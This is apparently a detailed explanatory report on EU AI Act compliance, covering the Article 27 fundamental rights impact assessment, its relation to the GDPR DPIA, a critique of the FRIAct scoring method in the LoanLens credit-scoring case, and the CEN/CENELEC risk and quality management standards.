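The deployer must complete the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an impact assessment the provider has already carried out. Vendors with many customers will probably offer pre-filled assessments. A vendor can describe its model's error rates for every customer, but it can't know an individual bank's staffing, complaint procedure or local borrowers.

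After that, the deployer must update the information when it "considers" that one of the six items has changed or is out of date. When the invented bank expanded into another region and measured a gap of 4.1 points, both the affected groups and the risks changed, so it would have had to revise items (c) and (d). The Act sets no interval for reviews, so a deployer that measures nothing after launch will rarely find a reason to update.

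The deployer must also notify the market surveillance authority of the results and attach the completed template. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for approval. A deployer may be exempt from notifying if an authority has, for exceptional reasons such as public security, allowed the system to be used before its conformity assessment.

Article 27 does not require deployers to publish their FRIAs. Outside areas such as policing and migration, public authorities have to enter a summary of their findings in the EU database, but banks and insurers do not. A person refused a loan will therefore usually have no access to the bank's FRIA, even in summary.

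### How the FRIA relates to the DPIA

A bank that scores loan applicants must also carry out a DPIA, because it uses personal data to make important decisions about people. The two assessments share some content, including the description of the process and part of the risk analysis.

| | DPIA (Article 35 GDPR) | FRIA (Article 27 AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk | First use of a listed high-risk system by certain deployers |
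| Content | Description, necessity and proportionality, risks to rights and freedoms, safeguards | Six items; no test of necessity |
| Views of the people affected | The organisation must seek them "where appropriate" | Optional, under a recital |
| Role of the authority | The organisation must consult it beforehand if a high risk remains | Receives the results, normally in every case |

Article 27(4) of the 2024 Act dealt with the overlap in one sentence. If a DPIA already met one of the article's obligations, the FRIA "shall complement" it. Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues criticised this wording in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* for leaving unclear how to coordinate the two duties, especially where the deployer had bought the system and had no part in its design.

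Under the text as amended in 2026, the deployer may cross-reference the relevant sections of the DPIA in the FRIA or copy the relevant parts into it. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* and a second unofficial copy of the law with the same title both give this wording. Paragraph 5 now requires the template to allow for both options where relevant.

This saves the deployer from writing the same description twice, but as before, the DPIA must already meet the obligation in question. An authority cannot judge a FRIA full of cross-references without the DPIA, so a deployer that does not want to send the whole DPIA should copy the relevant parts into the FRIA.

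How much a DPIA can contribute depends on how wide a range of rights its assessors considered. The GDPR refers to people's "rights and freedoms", so in law a DPIA extends beyond privacy. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for researchers who apply for EU funding, sets out a separate method for assessing rights. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports the note's argument that, in practice, assessors carrying out DPIAs give little attention to other rights and justify their decisions in data protection terms, which hides their reasoning about everything else. An assessor who thought only about data protection might approve the invented credit model with the postcode still in it, provided the data were accurate and lawfully collected.

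Some deployers will prefer to do both assessments in one document. The 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network for data protection officers, combines them. It begins with a shared description of the personal data, the AI system and the parties involved. The deployer then decides which assessments it needs before starting the DPIA. Sharing the description saves work without forcing the analysis of rights into data protection categories.

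### The Commission's draft template

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that Article 27(5) requires. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The draft's questions follow the order of Article 27(1), so a deployer works through the same six items, starting with its processes and ending with its complaint procedure.

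A draft explanatory notice comes with the template and covers which deployers need to make an assessment, when, and how their duty relates to the provider's. All three points matter to engineers. For example, a private clinic needs to know whether it provides a public service, and a bank needs to know how far it can rely on the vendor's risk work.

Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to try the template on one of their own systems, and they had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer. If too many volunteer, the AI Office may select cases to balance areas of use, types and sizes of deployer, and Member States. The trial can show whether people understand the questions and how long they need to answer them. Checking whether the answers are right will be harder, because it requires someone who knows what happened to the people affected.

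Deployers will in practice have to use the template, although Article 27(5) describes it as a help to them. Article 27(3) requires them to submit the completed template, and the Commission confirms that they will need to use the final version to prepare the FRIA. The Commission also plans an online tool for filling it in. An organisation that already has its own method can keep it, but will have to transfer the results to the Commission's form.

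### Rating the harm to a right

Since Article 27(1) contains no scale for harm, a deployer that wants to compare risks or set priorities has to find one elsewhere. Mantelero's 2026 note offers a scale without numbers. For each right separately, as Rijo describes it, the assessor considers four things:

- how likely the harm is;
- how many people it could reach;
- how bad it would be;
- how hard it would be to put right.

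The first two concern likelihood, and the other two concern severity. Each right gets a final rating of low, medium, high or very high, and the assessor does not average the ratings across rights.

The ban on averaging is easy to justify. Suppose a credit score poses a low risk to data protection and a very high risk to non-discrimination. Scoring those levels as 1 and 4 and taking the mean would give 2.5, a moderate-looking figure that describes neither risk. Averaging would also imply that good data security makes up for discrimination.

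With verbal levels, two assessors can still disagree about where "high" ends and "very high" begins, but a reader can at least see which right they disagree about. The note also gives examples of how AI can affect rights under 35 articles of the EU Charter, which makes assessors less likely to overlook a right. For credit scoring and for life and health insurance, these examples include consumer protection.

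Mantelero wrote the note for the ethics review of research projects, and its legal notice states that it "does not constitute official EU guidance". The note describes its method as aligned with the AI Act but, as Rijo points out, cites only the 2024 version of the law. This hardly affects the rating of harm, since the six items in paragraph 1 have not changed since then. A bank could use the ratings for item (d) but would still have to complete the Commission's template.

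*APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a desktop program from the Catalan data protection authority that takes a similar approach. The program is free and runs on Windows, macOS and Linux. The deployer rates four risk indicators for each right that the system affects. This gives small organisations a consistent record, but the software cannot check whether the person entering the ratings knows anything about the people concerned.

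### FRIAct and its test case, LoanLens

FRIAct, a method by Cosentini and colleagues, combines a questionnaire about the system with a matrix of rights to produce a score for each right. Seven of the ten researchers work at Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, so they know the position of a deployer first-hand.

The questionnaire begins with unscored questions about purpose, duration and affected groups. Technical questions follow, and the team gives each answer a risk level from 1 to 10. These levels are averaged within each section, and the section averages are then averaged to give the Questionnaire Risk Indicator (QRI). The assessment stops if the answers show, for example, that nobody has examined the input data for bias or that staff cannot override the system.

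In the matrix, the team rates each right from 1 to 10 on the following dimensions:

- intensity: how bad the worst outcome would be;
- effort of remediation: how hard it would be to correct;
- likelihood: how probable a harmful error is;
- robustness, only after launch: 10 minus the system's performance out of 10, so that 80% accuracy gives 2.

The calculation then runs as follows:

> Severity = (intensity + effort) / 2
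>
> Probability = likelihood before launch; (likelihood + robustness) / 2 afterwards
>
> Impact significance = severity × probability
>
> FRIAct score = 0.3 × QRI (as a percentage) + 0.7 × impact significance

A score below 50 passes. From 50 up to 75, the team must take measures or monitor the risk before development continues, and at 75 or more it must rethink the system. Cosentini and colleagues call the weights and thresholds arbitrary starting points.

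The test case, LoanLens, is a fictitious but realistic credit-scoring system. A conventional machine-learning model gives each applicant a score from 1 to 100. A chatbot built on an outside supplier's language model reports the score to bank staff and answers their questions about the applicant's documents. The staff make the final decision on about a thousand applications a week.

The technical questionnaire shows how much of a FRIA depends on engineers. They have to explain what kind of model they use, why a simpler one would not do, how they checked the data for bias, which accuracy metric they chose, and how staff can stop the system. For the language model, they could give only second-hand answers. The supplier assured the bank that it had analysed its data for bias, but the bank had no direct access to that data. The team still rated the answers on bias at 3 out of 10, a fairly low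 risk, although the supplier's assurance was unverified.

The six sections scored 7.5 for the deployment process, 2.4 for data and fairness, 1.2 for transparency, 4.0 for performance, 1.0 for human oversight and 2.5 for monitoring. Their average, the QRI, is 3.1, or 31%. After launch, a new section on ownership and control scored the maximum of 10, which raised the QRI only to 4.1.

The team then scored nine rights. It gave each an effort score of 2 and a likelihood score of 1 because it expected human oversight to catch errors and make them easy to correct.

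| Rights in the EU Charter | Intensity | Severity | Score before launch | Score after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity; freedom to conduct a business; property; integration of persons with disabilities; access to services of general economic interest | 10 | 6 | 13.5 | 18.6 |
| Family and professional life | 8 | 5 | 12.8 | 17.03 |
| Rights of the elderly | 7 | 4.5 | 12.45 | 17.03 |
| Liberty and security; right to marry and found a family | 6 | 4 | 12.1 | 16.5 |

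For human dignity before launch, severity is (10 + 2) / 2 = 6 and likelihood is 1, so the impact significance is 6. The score is 0.3 × 31 + 0.7 × 6 = 13.5. The published figures contain two errors. The scored transparency answers average 1.5, not 1.2, and family and professional life should score 17.55 after launch. Neither error affects the result, since every right passes easily.

The formula makes the assessment very hard to fail. With a likelihood of 1, the highest possible score before launch is 37, even if severity and every section of the questionnaire are at their maximum. If the team had instead rated a violation of human dignity as almost certain, at 9 out of 10, the score would have been 47.1, still a pass. After launch, human dignity would pass at any likelihood, because the formula averages likelihood with the model's accuracy. The questions that can stop the assessment are separate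 from the formula and are probably the better protection.

The likelihood of 1 is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the case. On FRIAct's scale, it means that a harmful error would occur only under exceptional conditions. Yet the credit model needs only 80% accuracy to go live, so up to 200 of the thousand weekly applications could get a wrong result. Some of those errors would favour the applicant, but staff would have to catch nearly all the others for a likelihood of 1 to be right. Staff must explain why they depart from the model's score but not why they follow it, which could discourage them from correcting it. The team also gave the chatbot the lowest risk of producing unexpected content, although it may answer one question in ten wrongly and still meet its target.

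Effort of remediation has a similar problem. Cosentini and colleagues define it as the effort needed to reverse a harmful outcome, but justify the score of 2 by how easily staff can override a decision. Staff can easily override a refusal on the day it is made, but if a family loses a flat because of it, overriding it three months later won't get the flat back.

The choice of rights matters even more, because the nine scored do not include privacy, data protection, non-discrimination or the right to an effective remedy. The questionnaire itself describes how credit scoring can disadvantage people because of ethnicity, gender or disability, so leaving out non-discrimination is a serious gap. The team also answered "not applicable" when asked whether affected people can understand the output, presumably because only staff use the chatbot. But a refused applicant needs to understand the output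 to contest the decision.

Most of these objections are possible only because FRIAct records its ratings and the reasons for them, and verbal levels would have been harder to check. A deployer could sensibly keep the technical questions and the written reasons, cover all the relevant rights, and drop the weighted total. In LoanLens, the total gives little information about individual rights, because before launch 9.3 of the 13.5 points for human dignity come from the general questionnaire. The recommendation to repeat the assessment at least every 12 to 18 months is also worth keeping, since Article 27 sets no interval.

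### Who should take part

In LoanLens, the research team decided how badly a wrongful refusal would affect an older or disabled applicant. The Act allows a deployer to make this kind of judgement itself. Under recital 96, deployers "could", where appropriate, involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, particularly when the system is used in the public sector. The recital does not require any deployer to do so.

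The Spanish consumer federation CECU wants much more. In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), it argues that a FRIA must be a deliberative process that includes affected groups and experts in both the field and fundamental rights. It also argues that deployers should document the discussions as well as the decisions, so that others can review them. In a shorter policy brief, CECU (2025) adds that deployers should publish the results and that an assessment must be able to halt a deployment. The brief also calls for authorities with the resources to review FRIAs and act when deployers fail to comply.

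Others also worry that the FRIA will become a form-filling exercise. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that reducing the FRIA to a checklist is tempting and dangerous. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) asked the Commission for meaningful public consultation on the template and guidance on conducting the assessment. FRA has also called for clear and consistent guidance. The Commission has now opened a consultation and drafted a notice, though the two-month comment period includes the Christmas holidays.

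However, the law also aims to keep compliance simple and limit its cost. One purpose of the template, under Recital 96, is to reduce the administrative burden, and Article 27(5) calls for compliance "in a simplified manner". A small town that uses one bought-in system to help decide on benefits may have nobody who can organise a public consultation. If every FRIA required one, the town might delay a useful system or hold a meeting that changes nothing.

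Mantelero stressed the importance of an expert-based assessment when discussing the template's design at a meeting that FRA organised in October 2024, according to DigiMed's *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI* (2025). An expert can recognise that a refusal without reasons affects the right to a remedy, while an applicant might describe the refusal only as unfair treatment. Relying on experts need not exclude affected people, and Mantelero's 2026 note has a section on participation.

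CECU's case is most convincing where the assessment depends on facts that the deployer doesn't have. Engineers can count errors from logs and lawyers can identify the rights at stake, but neither is likely to know what people do after a refusal or whether they understand the complaint form. These facts affect the ratings for severity and effort of remediation, where LoanLens relied most on its team's assumptions. A few interviews with debt advisers and refused applicants would improve those ratings, and would cost much less than full deliberation on every system. Interviews would not give the affected groups a say in the decision itself, which CECU also wants, and that claim is harder to dismiss for large public systems.

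The extra work would be modest for many deployers, because Article 35(9) of the GDPR already requires them to seek the views of the people concerned, where appropriate, when they carry out a DPIA. The Catalan template has a section for those views. A bank could ask about refusals and complaints in its DPIA interviews and use the answers in both assessments.

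## The European standards for risk and quality management

The Commission is writing the deployer's form itself, but it has asked Europe's standards organisations to write the standards for providers. They are to specify what Article 9 leaves open, such as how to estimate a risk and who approves a measure. The organisations published the first standard, on quality management, in July 2026. The standard on risk management, which will shape most of a provider's impact assessment, is still a draft.

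### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies from 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom and Türkiye. CENELEC handles electrical engineering, and CEN handles most other fields. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards for the Act in working groups of experts.

In May 2023, while the Act was still being negotiated, the Commission asked CEN, CENELEC and the telecoms standards body ETSI to prepare standards for it, as Euronews (2025) reported. The Commission later revised the request, known as M/593, to fit the final text. Once JTC 21 has a draft, it goes to enquiry, in which each national body invites comments in its own country and then votes. The committee then revises the text, the national bodies hold a formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. The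 Commission reviews the published standard and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

In October 2025, with the standards running late, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that they can skip the formal vote on any of these drafts whose enquiry has a positive outcome. JTC 21 will then deal with the comments in the next version. They describe this as exceptional and temporary. It saves months, but a hospital or charity that spots a mistake during the enquiry may have to wait until the next edition for the correction.

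The quality management standard, EN 18286, still went to a formal vote. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives the enquiry dates, and CEN and CENELEC's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives the date of the vote.

| Stage | Who acts | EN 18286, quality management | prEN 18228, risk management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | May 2023, later revised | May 2023, later revised |
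| Enquiry | National bodies | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Began 7 May 2026 |
| Formal vote | National bodies | Closed 11 June 2026 | Only if they do not skip it |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC | July 2026 | Planned for 30 March 2027 |
| Citation | Commission | 14 October 2026 | None yet |

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. Since that citation, a provider that follows the standard has had a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers, but the provider must still prove that it followed the standard.

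Citation also affects who assesses some biometric systems. Under Article 43, providers of these systems may carry out the conformity assessment themselves only if they have fully applied cited standards or "common specifications", which are rules the Commission can adopt when standards are missing or inadequate. Otherwise, an outside body must do the assessment.

### EN 18286: how the company runs its compliance

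A quality management system consists of the procedures, roles and records a company uses to ensure that all its products meet their requirements. Many companies already have one under ISO 9001, where quality includes meeting customers' expectations. CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the enquiry draft, instead defines quality as compliance with the AI Act. Under this definition, a credit-scoring system that satisfies banks but breaks the Act's rules on bias would be a low-quality product.

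Under this draft, the provider first works out which legal requirements apply to each of its AI systems. For each requirement, it then chooses whether to use a cited standard, a common specification, another standard or its own method. If it chooses either of the last two, it must justify the choice in the technical documentation, with evidence that it meets the requirement in full. The draft's example is a maker of fall detectors that develops its own technical solution from a detailed risk assessment.

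Top management must make someone responsible for ensuring that risk management covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety. It must also make one specific role responsible for approving risk controls. In the invented credit score example, the head of product and the company's lawyer signed entry H-07 together, so the company would have to decide which of them is responsible for approving the controls. The company may outsource the work but stays responsible for it.

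The rest is closer to what engineers know from software quality. The provider controls versions of its documents and sends any change to whoever approved the original or to someone with the same background information. It also needs procedures for suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after launch and serious incidents. The quality system documentation covers all the provider's AI systems together, and the provider writes it for auditors. A short clause covers environmental sustainability.

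An annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights is "informative", which in a standard means that it offers guidance nobody has to follow. A note in the definitions lists optional ways to verify that a provider has dealt with risks to rights, including consultation with people who may be affected or organisations that represent them, review by independent experts, and testing in real conditions.

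EN 18286 has a more modest legal effect than CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests, which says the standard "changes everything" and presents it as a clearer route to demonstrating conformity, especially with Article 17. The presumption of conformity reportedly covers only Article 17(1), which lists what a quality management system must contain, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), on drawing up and updating the technical documentation. If so, a company that fully follows EN 18286 gains no presumption that its risk management is adequate, that its data are suitable or that its technical file contains everything in Annex IV.

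Even the presumption of conformity with Article 17 was in some doubt. The European Commission's revised request describes a presumption for Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the system itself. Smith wrote only that the standard would "hopefully" confer one for Article 17. By citing the standard, the Commission appears to have settled the matter in favour of providers.

JTC 21 reused parts of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023, but did not adopt it as a whole. Smith reports that the AI Office considered the standard not fully aligned with the final Act. The draft of EN 18286 has an annex that maps its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can therefore keep many of its procedures, but the certificate gives it no presumption of conformity.

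### prEN 18228: from hazard to harm

A company could have all these procedures in place and still estimate its risks badly. CEN and CENELEC's 71-page draft *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228) deals with this problem. It is for providers and covers risks to other people, not risks to the company itself, such as bad publicity.

Risk has the same meaning as in the Act: the probability of harm combined with its severity. The draft breaks the route to harm into stages, as safety engineers do. "Risk scenario" comes between hazard and hazardous situation in the annexes and seems to play the part of the "sequence of events" in ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices. The committee also took its definition of the risk management file from that standard. Applied to the invented credit score, the stages look like this:

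| Term | Meaning | Credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | Location data that stand in for ethnic origin |
| Risk scenario | The events that expose people to the hazard | The model learns from old loans in a few districts, and the bank refuses anyone above a cut-off |
| Hazardous situation | People are exposed | A minority applicant who would repay asks for a loan |
| Harm | Damage to health or interference with a fundamental right | The bank refuses the loan because of where the applicant lives |

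Separating the stages helps a team see where it can intervene. The team can remove the postcode, change the cut-off, have a loan officer review the refusal, or give the applicant a quick way to contest it.

The stages also help in calculating probability, which includes people's exposure to the hazardous situation and whether the harm can be avoided or limited. Version C of the invented model would wrongly refuse about 90 more minority applicants a year than if both groups had the same error rate. If loan officers reverse a third of the wrongful refusals in each group, about 60 of those 90 remain. A team that claims this reduction needs evidence that loan officers do reverse a third of wrongful refusals.

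Some of the definitions widen the range of hazards a company should consider. Foreseeable misuse can be intentional, so the company should consider a bank that deliberately adds a postcode rule as well as one that does so by mistake. Vulnerable groups include people under 18, people with characteristics protected by discrimination law, and people whose livelihood depends on the system's decisions. Vulnerability can also be temporary, for example after a job loss, so a credit-scoring team might test its model on people who recently became unemployed. A check for ethnic or gender bias would miss this group.

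### The provider sets the limit

Providers must establish objective criteria for accepting risks, but the draft's scope states that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Management sets a policy, and the provider derives from it one set of criteria for individual residual risks and another for the overall residual risk.

The invented company's 3-point limit is objective in that anyone with the data can check whether the model meets it, but a competitor could follow the same process with a limit of 1 or 5 points.

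Leaving out a numerical limit on acceptable risk is reasonable, because the standard has to cover exam scoring, border control and recruitment, and no single figure would make sense for all of them. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also leaves the acceptable level to the manufacturer. But for a pacemaker, an outside body examines the manufacturer's reasoning before the device is sold. Most providers of listed AI systems assess their own systems, so nobody else has to see the limit they chose before the system starts to affect people.

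The draft defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". A small software company has no obvious way to find out what those values are, though court decisions, regulators' guidance and asking people would help. A note to the definition of consultation describes it as useful when a provider sets its criteria for acceptable risk, and the draft allows "proxies", such as charities or ombudspersons, to speak for those affected. An annex of about a page covers the evidence behind the criteria. An authority reading the risk management file should probably start with the reasons for the limit on acceptable risk.

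If the Commission cites the standard without restrictions, an authority that finds a limit too generous will need evidence that the result falls short of Article 9 even though the provider followed every step. The Commission could avoid this by excluding the clauses on acceptability from the presumption of conformity, or by publishing limits for particular uses such as consumer credit.

### Controls and the risk management file

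Article 9 sets the order of risk control measures, starting with design changes. Clause 9 of the draft, on the "hierarchy of risk control", is meant to turn that order into a procedure. The provider applies the hierarchy, implements and verifies each measure, evaluates the remaining risk, and checks that its controls are complete.

Verification means confirmation through objective evidence. If the company relies on loan officers to catch wrongful refusals, an instruction in the manual is weak evidence that they do. A log showing how many refusals they reviewed and reversed would be much better evidence. For technical measures, the provider has to take account of the state of the art, which here means generally accepted good practice, so a team does not have to use a bias-reduction method published last month and not yet tried in a product.

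The risk management file is the set of records and documents that all this work produces. It can be a collection of linked documents, which suits teams that already keep test reports and change logs in separate tools. The test plan has to be in it. The clauses correspond to the invented example as follows:

| Clauses | Task | Credit score |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 to 4.5 | Policy, competent staff, acceptability criteria, plan | Limit of 3 points, set before testing |
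| 6.2 | Identify intended purpose, misuse and hazards | Consumer loans up to €20,000; a bank adds its own postcode rule |
| 6.3 and 7 | Estimate and evaluate each risk | Version A has a gap of 10.0 points and fails |
| 8 | Plan tests, monitor them and report | Second sample kept aside; test report T-31 |
| 9 | Control the risk | Remove postcode and branch; officer reviews borderline refusals |
| 10 and 11 | Judge the overall residual risk and review the work | H-07 considered together with all other entries |
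| 12 | Collect and act on information from use | Bank reports a gap of 4.1 points; company reopens H-07 |

Clause 10 could make a difference in practice, because several hazards may each stay within their own limits while the same group of people bears most of them. An applicant who is young, poor and from a minority might face slightly higher error rates for each of those three reasons, and someone would notice this only by reading the log entries side by side.

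### How the draft handles fundamental rights

Harm to a right is harder to identify than a physical injury, which is an injury whether or not a law forbids it. The draft uses the legal concept of "interference", meaning any impairment of the protection that a right provides. An interference can occur without the person suffering a loss or knowing about it. For example, covert surveillance interferes with privacy even if its targets never notice. The views of affected people can count as evidence, but they do not determine whether an interference has occurred.

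This is a wide definition, and it makes acceptability a partly legal matter. The draft distinguishes three categories:

- absolute rights, which nobody may limit under any circumstances;
- qualified rights, with which the law permits interference on certain conditions;
- privately enforceable rights, which companies and individuals have a legal duty to protect, whereas other rights bind only the state.

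Privacy is a standard example of a qualified right. A bank that checks an applicant's income interferes with privacy, usually lawfully, so the provider has to ask whether the interference is justified as well as how likely it is. Risk management accepts some probability of almost any harm, but this method fails for absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured, because no interference with them is lawful. A provider could still tolerate a very small chance of an unforeseen failure, but it could not design a system that interferes with such a right in one case in a thousand and call the rate acceptable.

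Annex C gives about five pages of guidance on these problems. One part covers how the protection of rights varies, and another covers how to set acceptability criteria for interferences. Like the quality standard's annex on consultation, Annex C is informative, so a provider can ignore it and still follow the standard.

The committee seems to have trimmed the treatment of rights and society during drafting. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 took several definitions from the then-current version of prEN 18228. Its definition of severity listed factors for rights: the nature and strength of the harm, the number of people, whether anyone can remedy it, and whether it falls on children or others at particular risk. The definition in the May 2026 draft has no such list. The scope also changed. A Slovenian summary in the catalogue entry still describes risks to individuals, organisations, the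 market and society, but the current English scope mentions only health, safety and fundamental rights.

The shorter scope fits Article 9 more closely, which should make it easier for the Commission to cite the standard. The list of severity factors would have given engineers something definite to assess, so its removal is a greater loss for them unless the clause on risk estimation covers the same factors. A provider can still use those factors, which resemble Mantelero's four considerations.

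### Environmental damage counts only through people

The definition of harm also changed between drafts. The version quoted in October 2025 included damage to property or the environment. In the May 2026 draft, such damage counts as harm only when it can injure people's health or interfere with their rights.

Suppose an AI system controls the valves in a chemical plant and an error releases waste into a river. The provider has to assess the risk if a town takes its drinking water from the river. If the waste kills only fish, the damage falls outside the definition unless someone can connect it to a person's health or rights.

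Article 9 has the same limit, so JTC 21 could hardly have obtained a presumption of conformity for anything wider. But the result is odd because the draft repeats the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes serious harm to the environment whether or not people are harmed. A provider may therefore have to report environmental harm that the standard never required it to consider.

### Where the drafts stand

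JTC 21 finished its draft of prEN 18228 in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The German consultation ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The catalogue still lists the draft at the enquiry stage, with publication planned for 30 March 2027.

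That date would be eight months before the duties for listed uses begin. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after publication. At the same pace, it would cite the risk standard around the end of June 2027, leaving providers five months to adapt. They would also need prEN 18229-1, a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that is still in preparation, because prEN 18228 incorporates some of its content. A provider that waits for these standards before starting its hazard log will probably be late.

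JTC 21 had also planned a separate work item on fundamental rights impact assessment. On 30 September 2025, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed the registration of all new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The pause was to last until the enquiry on the requested standards. The pause probably stopped the work item, because the request concerns requirements for providers and their systems, while Article 27 requires deployers to do the assessment. For now, deployers can use the Commission's draft template and borrow from other sources, including international standards such as ISO/IEC 42005 and IEEE 7000.

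### Whether a standard can certify respect for rights

An article in the journal *Internet Policy Review* argues that standards cannot certify respect for fundamental rights, because violations depend on context and only a judge can establish them. The credit score shows why this is plausible. Under EU law, a rule that looks neutral but puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it. A committee writing a standard in 2026 cannot know whether a 1-point gap will meet that test. The gap might be justified if the model prevents many bad loans and no fairer model exists, but it might become unlawful a year later, when a competitor shows that a fairer model works just as well.

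The draft's definitions are consistent with this view. Their notes refer to court decisions and state that the scope and content of rights can change over time.

Safety also depends on context. A toy that meets every standard can still injure a child, and a judge may still have to decide whether the manufacturer is liable. Toy standards are useful despite this. But a laboratory can test whether a toy's eye comes off when pulled with a set force, and there is no comparable test for an unjustified refusal of credit.

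The argument also proves less about the AI Act than it might seem to, because a presumption of conformity concerns the Act's requirements and does not bind a court hearing a discrimination claim. A rejected applicant can sue the bank even if the vendor followed every standard in the Official Journal. The practical danger is that a bank may take the vendor's declaration as proof that the score is fair, and an authority with few staff may inspect other systems first. Leaving everything to judges also has a drawback, since courts hear only the cases people bring, and few applicants know that a model treated them differently.

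A common reply is that standards can at least specify process and measurement. The reply is convincing on process. Standards can require a team to set its limit before testing, report error rates by group, name the person who accepted the risk and keep the evidence. These records do not decide whether a right was violated, but they would make the case much easier for a judge to decide.

Measurement is more difficult, because choosing a metric involves a view of fairness. Suppose that 95% of majority applicants and 90% of minority applicants would repay, and that in both groups a model refuses 8.5% of those who would repay and 62% of those who would not. The gap is zero by the invented company's metric, which covers only people who would repay, but the bank refuses 11.2% of all majority applicants and 13.9% of all minority applicants, a gap of 2.7 points. The company asks the bank in its instructions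 to monitor these overall rates, so vendor and bank could disagree about the same model without either making a mistake. A standard could require both figures, but deciding which one matters more is a political or legal choice.

In a 2023 discussion paper, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, asked who should make such choices. It found that the standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret rights. More participation by civil society would bring in other viewpoints, but the institute thought it unlikely to give the drafters the political and legal guidance they needed, so it also proposed new institutional arrangements.

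The European Commission (2025) acknowledged in a reply to Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that studies lobbying, that including fundamental rights in product safety law might appear as a new challenge, and said the standards had to address it properly. JTC 21 has since made an agreement with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The agency can help engineers understand how courts have interpreted a right and can point out when a draft gets the law wrong. It has no power to decide individual disputes, so the agreement addresses the concern about expertise better than the one about legitimacy.

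### Who sits on the committee, and who can see its work

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21. Euronews reported that 54 of them represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Microsoft and IBM had four members each. Civil society made up 9%. Companies have the engineers who know what is technically possible, so their large share is to be expected. But they also have an interest in letting providers decide what level of risk is acceptable.

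The Union funds and recognises certain organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses. According to a training presentation by CEN and CENELEC (2026), these organisations can see the working documents, join working groups as experts and comment on drafts. They can also submit formal opinions, which national bodies see while they are voting. They are only observers on the committee itself, so a trade union's expert can help write a clause on hiring software but cannot vote on whether to keep it.

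In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. The organisation wanted public minutes and more balanced representation. According to the Ombudsman's letter opening the inquiry, the Commission had told the organisation that the minutes and the list of participants circulate only among participants, for reasons of data protection and copyright. In the same letter, the Ombudsman asked what the Commission would do about deficient standards and whether it would replace them with common specifications.

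The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) says that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. She published the request two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

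The Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC. Data protection is a weak reason for keeping whole minutes secret, since the committee could remove names and still publish the arguments. Copyright matters more to the standards bodies, because they sell their documents. In Germany, even the draft of prEN 18228 costs at least €173.40. Public minutes would show outsiders why JTC 21 narrowed its definition of harm between October 2025 and May 2026, and whose experts asked for the change.

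## International standards for impact assessment and ethical design

The European drafts leave out most of a system's effects on society and nature, such as job losses or fish deaths. Several voluntary standards and methods cover these effects. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing the impact of a single AI system, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages all its AI. IEEE 7000 is for teams that are still deciding what to build. The Council of Europe and UNESCO have also each published an assessment method.

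None of these gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because none is a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited.

### ISO/IEC 42005: assessing one system

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42005 in May 2025. BSI's British edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), defines an AI system impact assessment as a "formal, documented process" for considering impacts on individuals, groups and societies. The standard is for organisations that develop, provide or use AI, so both providers and deployers could follow it. A copy costs 181 Swiss francs from ISO (ISO, 2025).

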